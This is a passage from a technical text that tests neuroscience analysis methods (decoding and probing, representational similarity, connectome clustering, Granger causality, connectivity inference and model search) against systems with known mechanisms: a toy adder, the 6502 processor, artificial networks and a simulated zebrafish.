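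| A | B | P | G | P + G | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear decoder with a weight of 1 on each of P and G decodes A OR B correctly every time. Yet no gate in the adder computes A OR B or receives it as an input. CARRY equals A OR B whenever C is 1, but only because P and G reach it by separate routes. In the variant, the extra OR gate computes A OR B, and H uses the result. The decoder scores 100 per cent on both circuits, so its score doesn't distinguish the circuit that uses A OR B from the one that doesn't.

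Damaging the signals a decoder reads can mislead an experimenter about whether a circuit uses the decoded value. If the experimenter holds P at 0, the decoder gives the wrong answer whenever exactly one of A and B is 1. In the adder, CARRY also fails, on the inputs 011 and 101. In the variant, CARRY is unaffected, because there P feeds only SUM. The experimenter would conclude that the adder uses A OR B to compute the carry and the variant does not, when the opposite is true.

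Recording the extra gate as well would not be enough to correct this, because a decoder for the variant could score perfectly with all its weight on that gate, all of it on P and G, or some on each. The weights therefore don't show which components the circuit relies on.

Decoding can succeed even on a system that hasn't learned anything. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that a linear decoder could read their easy variable with at least 98 per cent accuracy from a network they had not yet trained. The variable was one of the network's inputs, and the random connections passed on enough of it for the decoder to read.

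### Probing studies of language models

Around 2020, when many researchers were using probes to find out what grammar a language model had learned, some found that a probe can detect information that does not help a network with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with their task, since it never varied. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one such network's activity with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on ordinary sentences and 50 per cent for guessing.

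Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which other researchers had trained on a different task. With random starting values, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent but remained nearly the same for both kinds of network. The software that sorted the sentences by tense also made mistakes, so the data may have included a few sentences in other tenses. An artificial task avoided both problems. The networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

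Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses particular information by removing it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activity, then deleted the directions in the activity that the probe relied on. They repeated this until no new probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how often the model could still identify the word, compared with about 94 per cent of the time before the deletions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

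| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
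| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could accurately identify where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing them eliminated 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful.

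Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (0.085), although six cases are too few to rule out a relationship. The results also depend on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the start and end of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

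Later work found similar gaps in newer models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of cases where the model had chosen the wrong one from about 50 candidates. The information had therefore reached the last layer without determining the output. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only parts of that system predicted how people categorised the object.

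Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe's weights identify the parts of a model that affect its answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and used a probe for truth on its activity. They then broke the activity into features and ranked them once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

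Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer changed that answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2 per cent of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features.

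A fairer comparison used no information about the model's sensitivity. Choosing 16 features by both the probe's weights and the features' activity changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent when choosing by weights alone. The probe therefore helped find parts that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them, much like the interchangeable weights in the adder's variant.

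### Comparing two systems by their population activity

Researchers also use population activity to judge whether two systems, such as a brain area and an artificial network, work alike. They need a method that doesn't require matching individual neurons to individual units.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by which stimuli produce similar responses in each. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and measures the distance between each system's responses to every pair of stimuli. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

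Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses covariances, which measure how far two units rise and fall together across the stimuli. In its linear form,

CKA = S₁₂ ÷ √(S₁₁ × S₂₂)

S₁₂ is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the same sums within the first system and within the second. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if the researcher rescales all the activity or rotates it. A rotation mixes the units without changing the distances between responses.

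The five gates that the adder and its variant share have an RSA of 0.85 across the eight inputs. Adding three spare copies of the SUM gate to the adder doesn't change how it calculates its outputs, but its RSA with the original is only 0.82, because every difference in SUM now counts four times and this changes the order of the distances. The variant, which has a different carry mechanism, therefore has a higher RSA with the adder than the same adder with redundant gates does.

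Comparisons between trained networks can be equally misleading. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that a network computing both an easy and a hard variable looked very similar to one computing only the easy variable, and very different from one computing only the hard variable. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks also resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easy tasks. The researchers note that this affects a common standard in neuroscience, which treats the similarity between two people's brain activity as the best score a model could achieve. A model might reach that score by matching only the strongest shared signals.

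Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested these measures by changing how a network organises its units. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and analysed a layer of 800 units. Some networks had a second training goal, which made units with the same preferred digit respond alike and units with different preferences respond differently. They trained 20 networks of each kind from different random starting points.

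| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Accuracy on clear images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the units that drive different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of channels with similar weights to prefer the same digit | 0.277 | 0.501 |

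Measured by RSA and CKA, the clustered networks were as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to one another. But the clustered networks' units were tuned more sharply to single digits, and the sets of units that different digits relied on overlapped less. Bertram and colleagues propose a measure that compares how units are arranged according to their responses, and it fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

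The evidence for these differences varies in strength. The extra training goal was meant to sharpen tuning, so the sharper tuning is notable only because the similarity scores did not reflect it. The difference in robustness is small and was not statistically significant at any single level of blur. The researchers estimated which units drive each digit by calculation, not by disabling units. RSA and CKA do have some sensitivity, since they fell to 0.897 and 0.936 in a separate series of networks trained with a clustering goal five times as strong.

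Bertram and colleagues also analysed recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA scores with the full population close to their maximum. A model could therefore score highly against a brain area while resembling only a small part of it. They acknowledge that earlier work had already shown that these scores measure what a linear decoder can read, and that the scores were not designed to show that two systems have the same circuits.

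### What a decoder can establish

A decoder that succeeds on new data shows that the recorded activity contains at least as much information about the variable as the decoder extracts. Any later stage that receives the same activity could use that information too. Decoding is therefore useful for finding out what a brain area could pass on, or what someone could learn from a model's internal activity.

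Ravichander and colleagues point out that failing to decode a variable can be more informative than succeeding, because a system can't use information that isn't there. But a failure shows that the information is missing only if the decoder is at least as capable as the system's later stages. A linear decoder that receives A and B can get A XOR B right for at most three of the four combinations, yet the adder's P gate computes it perfectly from the same two inputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly with data that stay encrypted and are therefore deliberately hard to decode. They add that this is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason why brains and trained networks use simpler formats.

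*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful decoder, or probe, can memorise quirks of its training data or learn a calculation that the model itself never performs. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy. A high score from a simple probe is better evidence that the information was already accessible in the model.

To show that a system uses a variable, researchers have to change the variable and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes recent studies that use probes to find candidate directions in a model's activity and then test them this way. In the adder's variant, the right test is to hold the extra OR gate at 0 and leave P and G alone. The decoder still reads A OR B correctly from P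 and G, but CARRY fails on inputs 011 and 101, as expected if H received a signal that A and B were both 0.

The experimenter can run this test only after finding the extra gate, and a decoder that already scores 100 per cent from P and G gives no reason to look for it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues make the same point about experiments on networks and brains. Researchers usually intervene on variables that decoding or dimensionality reduction has picked out, so other variables that the system uses can remain undiscovered even when the intervention succeeds.

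## Wiring diagrams, correlations and rhythms

A complete map of a circuit's wires would show the extra OR gate in the adder's variant without any decoding. Many neuroscientists hope that connectomes will do the same for brains. The 6502 is a good test of that hope because its netlist is complete and nearly free of errors, whereas researchers who reconstruct brain tissue still can't identify every synapse with certainty.

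### Sorting transistors by their connections

A list of thousands of connections is too long to understand by reading, so researchers look for a shorter description. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015) describes a program that sorts components into types by how they connect. Jonas and Kording applied it to the mouse retina, the worm *C. elegans* and part of the 6502.

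The program uses a stochastic block model, which assumes that every component belongs to one hidden type. The types of two components, together with the distance d between them, determine how likely they are to be connected:

probability = p_min + (p_max − p_min) ÷ (1 + e^((d − μ) ÷ λ))

In the version for the chip, each pair of types has its own maximum connection probability, p_max, and its own μ, the distance at which the probability has fallen halfway to its minimum. The parameter λ sets how sharply the probability falls.

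Distance matters because a register consists of eight near-copies of one circuit, one for each bit. A transistor connects to its neighbours in its own copy but not to the matching transistors in the other seven. A model that ignores distance may therefore treat each neighbourhood as a separate type. On simulated data, an older block model without distance found too many types, each confined to a small area.

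The program also infers the number of types. It starts from a rule under which a component joins an existing type with a probability proportional to that type's size, and has a small chance of starting a new one. It then reassigns components over many rounds to find a grouping that makes the observed connections likely.

Jonas and Kording picked out by eye the region of the chip that holds the X, Y and S registers. The photographs didn't show which of a transistor's two switched terminals was the source and which was the drain, so they gave the program six tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of terminals. One of the transistor types it found contained the clocked transistors, which hold a stored bit. Two others contained transistors with a terminal connected to ground, most of which serve as inverters. Another type controlled whether the three registers read a value from a shared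 data line or write one to it.

These groups are real, but it is hard to say how good they are, because Jonas and Kording gave no agreement score for the chip. They gave one for the retina, where they hid some connections and had the program predict them. The area under the ROC curve was around 0.9, although the program merged many of the 71 cell types that anatomists distinguish. For the chip, the program found the groups without the schematics, but Jonas and Kording needed the schematics to describe what the transistors in each group mostly do.

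The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so a "type" here means a position in the wiring. Knowing these types is useful and gets partway to a description in terms of gates and registers. But it doesn't show how a particular set of transistors stores a byte, or when the processor uses it. In their later study of the chip, Jonas and Kording called the result "superficially impressive" but nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works.

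The netlist was far more valuable as the basis of the simulation, on which all the other experiments depended. The connections were enough to build the simulation because every transistor follows the same known rule. A brain's connectome doesn't come with an equivalent rule for neurons. Jonas and Kording point out that researchers can't yet reconstruct, along with the connections, which neurotransmitter each neuron uses, which ion channels it has, or how each synapse turns voltage into current.

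### Weak pairs and strong groups

Neuroscientists who have recordings but no wiring map often look at how components vary together. Jonas and Kording examined 64 randomly chosen transistors with close to average activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. A "spike word" is the pattern of which transistors spike at a given moment.

The transistors were strongly coordinated as a group, even though most pairs had little or no correlation. Jonas and Kording compared the distribution of spikes per word with the distribution in shuffled data, which lack any coordination between transistors, and the two were very different.

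Weak correlations can add up in this way when there are many components. If n transistors each have a variance of v and every pair has a correlation of r, then

variance of the total number of spikes = n × v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 64 transistors have a pairwise correlation of only 0.02, the variance of their total activity is 2.26 times what it would be if they were independent. A clock that makes many transistors switch at about the same time could easily produce correlations of this size.

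The adder also has weak pairwise correlations within a strongly coordinated group, but for a different reason. Across its eight inputs, no two of A, B and P are correlated, yet any two determine the third, because P is A XOR B. If the three were independent, all eight of their possible patterns would occur, but only four do. This joint pattern is the computation itself, whereas the one in the clock example gives no information about what the circuit computes. Finding weakly correlated pairs in a strongly coordinated group is therefore not enough to tell which kind of cause produced them.

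Researchers have found the same combination in recordings of neurons and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The processor produced closely matching statistics even though its parts interact in a very simple way.

### Regional averages and rhythms

An electrode outside the cells picks up a local field potential, a voltage that reflects the activity of many nearby neurons. Brain scanners also record averages over regions. Jonas and Kording imitated these signals by averaging transistor switching around chosen points on the chip. They gave closer transistors more weight, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, and smoothed the result over four time steps.

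They then calculated how much of each signal's variation occurred at each frequency. Power fell as frequency rose, roughly following a power law:

power ∝ 1 ÷ frequency^a

Brain signals often do the same, and some researchers take this as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, the idea that a system keeps itself close to a tipping point between order and disorder. This is very implausible for a processor designed to run instructions in a fixed order. The evidence for a power law in the processor is also limited. Jonas and Kording used windows of 256 samples, which cover only a 128-fold range of frequencies, and their smoothing would itself have reduced power at the upper end of that range.

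Different regions of the chip also had different rhythms. The periodic activity is real, but its frequencies and locations are by-products of the computation. For example, if a game repeats a loop of instructions every 25 clock cycles and uses the adders once per loop, the region around the adders will have a rhythm at 1/25 of the clock's frequency. Adding a five-cycle instruction elsewhere in the loop slows the rhythm to 1/30 of the clock's frequency, although the adders do the same work in each loop.

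Jonas and Kording had expected a clocked machine to produce much sharper frequency peaks. Neuroscientists sometimes attribute a broad mix of frequencies to the brain's variety of cells and chemical signals, but the chip produced a similar mix with a single type of switch.

### Granger causality

Correlation has no direction. Granger causality tries to supply one by asking whether the past of one signal, X, improves the prediction of another, Y, beyond what Y's own past already provides. The researcher fits two formulas:

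Y now = weighted sum of past Y + error 1

Y now = weighted sum of past Y + weighted sum of past X + error 2

Granger causality from X to Y = ln(variance of error 1 ÷ variance of error 2)

The result is 0 if X doesn't help. If adding X halves the variance of the error, the result is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the conditional version, both formulas also include the past of every other recorded signal, so the result measures only the improvement that X provides beyond those signals.

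Jonas and Kording applied the conditional version to averages from five regions of the chip: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. For each game they used 100 one-millisecond stretches and formulas that included the previous 20 steps. They compared four of the results with the known mechanism.

| Connection | Result of the analysis | Jonas and Kording's verdict |
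|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Influence | Right |
| Registers to accumulator | Influence | Right |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Influence, in Donkey Kong | Wrong, because the parts decode independently |
| Accumulator to registers | No influence, in Pitfall | Wrong, because the accumulator does affect the registers |

The analysis also found that the decoder influences the registers, which fits how its control signals open and close paths on the chip. But five regions have 20 possible directed connections, and judging four of them isn't enough to calculate precision or recall.

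Whether the Pitfall result is an error depends on whether the analysis is supposed to describe the chip or the recording. The wiring lets the accumulator send a byte to the registers, but this happens only when the program runs an instruction for it. If Pitfall rarely used such instructions during those milliseconds, "no influence" could fairly describe the recording, though not the chip. The wiring was the same in all three games, so any difference between their diagrams must come from the programs or from errors in the method.

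Both kinds of error are easy to produce on a clocked machine. Suppose X alternates between 0 and 1, and Y copies X one step later. X causes every change in Y, but Y also alternates, so Y's own past predicts it perfectly and the Granger causality from X to Y is 0. Now suppose a signal from elsewhere reaches X one step before it reaches Y. X's past then helps predict Y, although nothing passes between them. This could explain the false link within the decoder, since both parts respond to the same instruction byte. Including the shared signal in both formulas would remove the error, but only if the researcher has recorded it.

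### Inferring the adder's wires

We can score this kind of inference exactly on the adder by calculating the correlation between every pair of gates across the eight inputs.

| Pair | Correlation | Is there a wire? |
|---|---|---|
| P–H | 0.58 | Yes |
| G–CARRY | 0.58 | Yes |
| H–CARRY | 0.58 | Yes |
| P–G | −0.58 | No |
| H–SUM | −0.58 | No |
| SUM–CARRY | −0.50 | No |
| G–H | −0.33 | No |
| P–SUM | 0 | Yes |
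| P–CARRY | 0 | No |
| G–SUM | 0 | No |

A researcher who treats pairs as connected when their correlation is above 0.55 or below −0.55 would pick five pairs, three of them correctly. That is a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Someone picking five pairs at random would have an average precision of 0.4 and would get at least three right about 26 per cent of the time. The area under the ROC curve is 0.67, against 0.5 for guessing.

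Both false connections result from shared inputs. P and G both receive A and B, and H and SUM both receive P and C, so the signals in each pair are correlated without a wire between them. Keeping only the positive correlations would remove both errors and raise precision to 1. But a researcher would have no reason to choose that rule in advance, because many real circuits, including the 6502, contain gates that invert their input, and a wire into such a gate usually produces a negative correlation.

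The missed wire, P–SUM, is harder to detect. SUM equals P when C is 0 and the opposite of P when C is 1, so the correlation between P and SUM cancels out when C is equally often 0 and 1. More data would not reveal the wire, and neither would adding C to a linear formula. The researcher would have to test P and C in combination.

### Networks with known wiring

Neuroscientists know that correlated activity doesn't prove that neurons are connected. *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains*, a 2024 review, notes that "functional connectivity" refers only to an apparent correlation, whatever produces it. The review found 124 articles that tried to infer direct connections between neurons from their spikes, which is harder. Researchers can check such methods on simulated networks, where they know every connection.

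A good method should not infer a direct connection between two neurons that are correlated only because they share an input. *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks* (2024) simulated three neurons, the first of which drives the other two. The second and third fire in very similar patterns, but the method, which fits a model of the whole group, correctly found no direct connection between them. It also handled a chain of three neurons correctly, without adding a direct connection from the first to the third.

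Connections are harder to infer in larger networks with strong internal connections. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested a range of inference methods on simulated neurons arranged in a ring. Every neuron had the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and a single number scaled the strength of every connection. As Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) explains, a network with weak connections mainly responds to its input, while one with strong connections can sustain patterns of its own, as a memory does. In the strongly connected networks, even sophisticated methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected, and unlimited data from every neuron did not prevent these errors.

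Das and Fiete attribute the error to a mismatch between how the network works and the model fitted to it. In an extreme example from the adder, using a linear model to remove the effects of A and B before correlating P with G changes the correlation from −0.58 to −1, because P + 2G always equals A + B. The correction therefore strengthens the false connection it was meant to remove. A model that allowed A and B to act in combination would explain both gates completely and leave nothing to correlate. Some mismatch is inevitable with real neurons. As a partial remedy, Das and Fiete suggest using a simple suppressive input to push the network far from its usual state. They expect that even plain correlations from such data could give better estimates than sophisticated methods do from ordinary recordings.

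Newer work shows that inference can succeed under the right conditions. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived equations that link connections to correlations in a broad class of networks. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, and indirect routes through other neurons produce slower ones. At high enough frequencies, therefore, mainly the direct connections remain:

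correlation of i and j ≈ (effect of j on i) × (activity of j) + (effect of i on j) × (activity of i)

Each term is a function of frequency, and "activity" here means how much a neuron's own spiking varies at that frequency. Spikes take time to arrive, so the two effects appear on opposite sides of zero delay, which lets the method separate them. The influence of shared outside inputs also fades at high frequencies.

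To test this, Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each receiving connections from about 100 others. They used 5.6 hours of activity from 200 of the neurons. The reconstructed connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for excitatory neurons and 0.99 for inhibitory neurons. These correlations are high, especially with 80 per cent of the network unrecorded, but they don't show how many false connections a particular cutoff would produce.

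The derivation assumes that the neurons fire asynchronously and that their statistics stay constant over time. It excludes networks dominated by large collective patterns, which may be the same networks that caused trouble for Das and Fiete. Wakhloo and Mizera think the method may still work if those patterns change slowly enough. The 6502 severely violates the assumption of asynchrony because its clock synchronizes thousands of transistors.

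### Models that fit the recordings

Another approach is to train an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity and then study the network instead of the brain. *SynapsNet* (2024) compared two such methods on simulated data. An existing method, CURBD, reproduced the activity closely, with an explained variance of 0.93, but failed to recover the connections. SynapsNet recovered them, although its predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the activity. The comparison comes from SynapsNet's developers and may favour their method, but CURBD's result is enough to show that a close fit does not guarantee the right connections.

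One reason is that different explanations can fit the same activity. If two neurons respond to the same stimulus, a model can attribute the second neuron's activity to the stimulus or to a connection from the first. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that common ways of estimating both influences together give answers that are systematically wrong, not just uncertain. Choosing which influences to include before estimating their strength reduced the error.

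A model fitted to recordings of only some of a circuit's neurons can also have the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. In one, feedback sustains a pattern of activity, and the total is the activity's position along a line of stable states, called a line attractor. The other is a chain in which each stage passes the signal to later ones, with no feedback.

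The two circuits hold information in different ways. If a pattern feeds a fraction f of itself back, its activity fades with a time constant of

τ ÷ (1 − f)

where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. With f at 0.99, the memory lasts 100 times as long as it would in one neuron. In the chain, f is 0 for every pattern, and the memory lasts only because the signal takes time to travel through the stages.

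Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both fits were excellent. They calculated a "line attractor score", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's longest time constant to its second-longest. Earlier researchers had taken a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. A line attractor was qualitatively the right description of the first circuit, but completely wrong for the chain. A model with so few variables can't contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only through strong feedback.

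The error is different from the one Das and Fiete found. In a simpler, linear version of the test, where the model had the same kind of neurons as the circuit, Qian and colleagues proved that unlimited recordings from every neuron would recover the true connections. Missing neurons were enough to cause the failure, even when the model's neurons worked the same way as the circuit's. Qian and colleagues recommend checking a proposed attractor by directly disturbing the activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* applies a similar test to models of the cortex, checking whether they can predict what happens when an experimenter uses light to alter the activity of selected neurons.

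### Combining a wiring map with other evidence

A connectome can rule out many of the models that fit a recording. If someone knows all the adder's wires, and knows that each of its five gates is an AND, OR or XOR gate, there are 3 to the power 5, or 243, ways to assign the gates. Only two of them add correctly, and they differ only in whether CARRY is an OR gate or an XOR gate. The wiring and the task together almost determine the mechanism, although neither does so alone. Knowing what kinds of gate are possible also matters. If each gate could compute any of the 16 functions of two inputs, there would be 1,048,576 possible circuits, and 32 of them would add correctly.

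Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, applied the same strategy to a real brain. They built a network with the connections of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. This agreement is evidence about what the neurons do, but it doesn't fully test how they do it, because nobody has a complete account of the fly's mechanism to compare the model with.

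A simulated circuit allows a stricter test. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a "student" network had the same connections as a "teacher" but different neuron and synapse properties. Training the student on the teacher's task often failed to make its activity match the teacher's. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, applied the approach to two fly connectomes and found that recordings from a few neurons let the student predict the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance. A map can help even if it shows only which connections exist and not how strong they are. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used such a map to recover the mechanism of a simulated zebrafish, which an unconstrained model had missed.

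## Repeating the test on simulated brains and neural networks

The 6502 has one kind of switch and a clock that drives thousands of parts in step, so the methods might do better on a system more like a brain. Testing this requires such a system with a mechanism researchers can check. In 2022, Lindsay proposed using artificial neural networks for this. Their units add up weighted inputs from many other units and respond nonlinearly, roughly as neurons do, and training can make the networks good at difficult tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the primate visual cortex.

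Lindsay argues that a network need not work like a brain for the test to be fair. A good method should reveal something about two different species performing the same task, even if their brains solve it differently. It should therefore also work on a network that meets the method's assumptions. Networks do not meet the assumptions of some methods. Most artificial networks respond identically every time they receive the same input, so they have no trial-to-trial noise whose correlations a researcher could study. Lindsay also considers rhythms and local field potentials hard to reproduce in them.

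### What full access to a network supplies

An experimenter can read every connection strength in a trained network, record every unit on any input, and alter any part. This is enough to check a claim about wiring or measure the effect of any lesion. If an analysis of the network leaves something unexplained, researchers can't blame missing measurements, whereas in a brain study they could blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state.

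An experimenter with full access to a trained network has a complete description of it at Marr's level of implementation. They may still have no idea how the network solves its task, step by step, because nobody decides what each unit does.

Lindsay considers this ignorance an advantage. Test systems built by hand tend to contain the simple mechanisms that people already expect, so they may favour methods that can find only those mechanisms. With no known answer to check against, Lindsay would rely on the follow-up experiment that the highest of the four grades requires. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise, and a form of dimensionality reduction separates its activity into signals related to the digit and to the noise. If that description is right, removing the noise signals should improve the network's accuracy.

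A successful prediction of this kind is good evidence, but weaker than agreement with a known mechanism. Someone who mistakes the adder for its variant still predicts 77 of 80 lesion results correctly. A stricter test needs a brain-like system with a programmed mechanism.

### A simulated zebrafish with a known circuit

When the scene around a young zebrafish drifts, the fish turns and swims with it, which keeps the fish in place. The program simZFish simulates this reflex, including the water, the fish's eyes and body, and the circuit that connects the eyes to the body. The circuit is based on studies of real zebrafish, but its builders set every connection themselves. Lueckmann and colleagues used simZFish to test whether an automated search could recover a mechanism from recordings.

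They analysed 36 units, which form three groups.

| Group | Units | Main input | Memory of its own past activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretectum | 8 | One visual signal each | Fades gradually |
| Late pretectum | 24 | Early units | None |
| Command neurons | 4 | Late units | Fades very slowly |

Each early unit follows a simple rule:

new activity = (1 − α) × old activity + α × visual signal

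The value of α is 0.01 when the fish is resting and 0.002 when it is swimming. The lower value makes the units respond more slowly during rapid tail beats, so the fish's own movement doesn't register as movement of the scene. Late units add and subtract the early units' signals, so each responds to a particular pattern of motion across the two eyes. The command neurons then control how vigorously the fish swims and which way it turns.

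The team showed the simulated fish striped patterns moving in four combinations across its eyes and recorded 400,000 time steps. They used three of the combinations to build and test models and kept the fourth aside. Each model received the current activity of all 36 units, along with the visual signals and whether the fish was swimming, and predicted the next 256 steps.

Before starting the search, they ran the true circuit on this task with its visual input set to zero. It did worse than a rule that predicts no change, because the circuit's activity dies away without input, whereas in the recordings the moving stripes keep it going. A contest that withheld the visual input would therefore have ranked the true circuit below that rule.

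### Two searches and their best models

The search used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write each candidate model as a short Python program. Software trained each program on the recordings and measured its prediction error. The search then chose an existing program for the language model to modify, favouring programs with low errors but sometimes choosing ones it had rarely tried. It could produce up to 500 programs. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the search once without information about the circuit's structure and once with a description that included a map of which early units connect to which late units. The map did not show whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it was.

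Because they knew the circuit, they could compare each model's mechanism with the true one in two ways. The first comparison uses effective connectivity, which measures how strongly each unit influences each other unit one step later:

influence of unit j on unit i = change in i at the next step ÷ small change in j now

At rest, an early unit's true influence on itself is 0.99, because the unit keeps 99 per cent of its previous activity, and a late unit's is 0. Influences can vary with the units' activity, so the team averaged them over 11 activity levels with the visual input off. This gives a table of 36 × 36 influences for the model and another for the circuit. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables.

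The second comparison uses the impulse response, which is how activity develops after a sudden push. The team set either one unit or all units to full activity, turned off the visual input and let the system run for 256 steps. By the rule above, an early unit should fall to about 8 per cent of its starting activity if the fish is resting and to about 60 per cent if it is swimming. The error is the average difference between the model's activity and the circuit's.

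| | Best model without structural information | Best model with structural information |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Effective connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Impulse response error, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Impulse response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the first model predicted it almost perfectly for familiar motion, far better than standard forecasting methods did, but the model's mechanism was wrong. It largely missed the connections from early to late units and instead had late units influencing one another through connections that the real circuit lacks. Such a model can still predict familiar motion because the late units' recent activity is a good guide to what they will do next. Similarly, a signal's own past can prevent Granger causality from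 detecting its true cause. When the team pushed the model away from its usual activity, it oscillated in a way the real circuit does not.

The second model recovered which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, as well as their relative strengths. Its errors were over 30 times smaller for effective connectivity and over 5 times smaller for impulse responses.

The structural description went beyond a wiring map. It also specified that late units depend only on the current activity of early units and not on their own past, which ruled out the first model's main mistake in advance. A real connectome might show that late neurons don't connect to one another, but not that a neuron keeps no trace of its own earlier activity. The signs and strengths of the connections are a more impressive result, because the search had to infer them from the recordings. Those recordings were unusually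 good because they covered every unit the models had to explain and contained no measurement noise. In the experiments of Qian and colleagues, recording only 5 per cent of the neurons led to the wrong mechanism.

Comparing only the two winners also exaggerates the first search's disadvantage on new motion. Among the 50 best models from each search, the median error on new motion was 0.00833 without structural information and 0.00030 with it, a ratio of about 28, compared with more than 500 for the two winners. For effective connectivity, the median errors were 7.58 and 0.34, so the difference hardly depends on which models one compares.

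One of the team's recommendations is to judge models mainly by how well they predict responses to new stimuli. In these figures, that measure clearly separated the two searches, but among the models built without structural information it was a poor guide to which had the better mechanism. The winner of the first search did about 17 times worse on new motion than the median model from that search, but its effective connectivity error was only about 10 per cent larger than the median model's.

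### AI agents in a simulated fly

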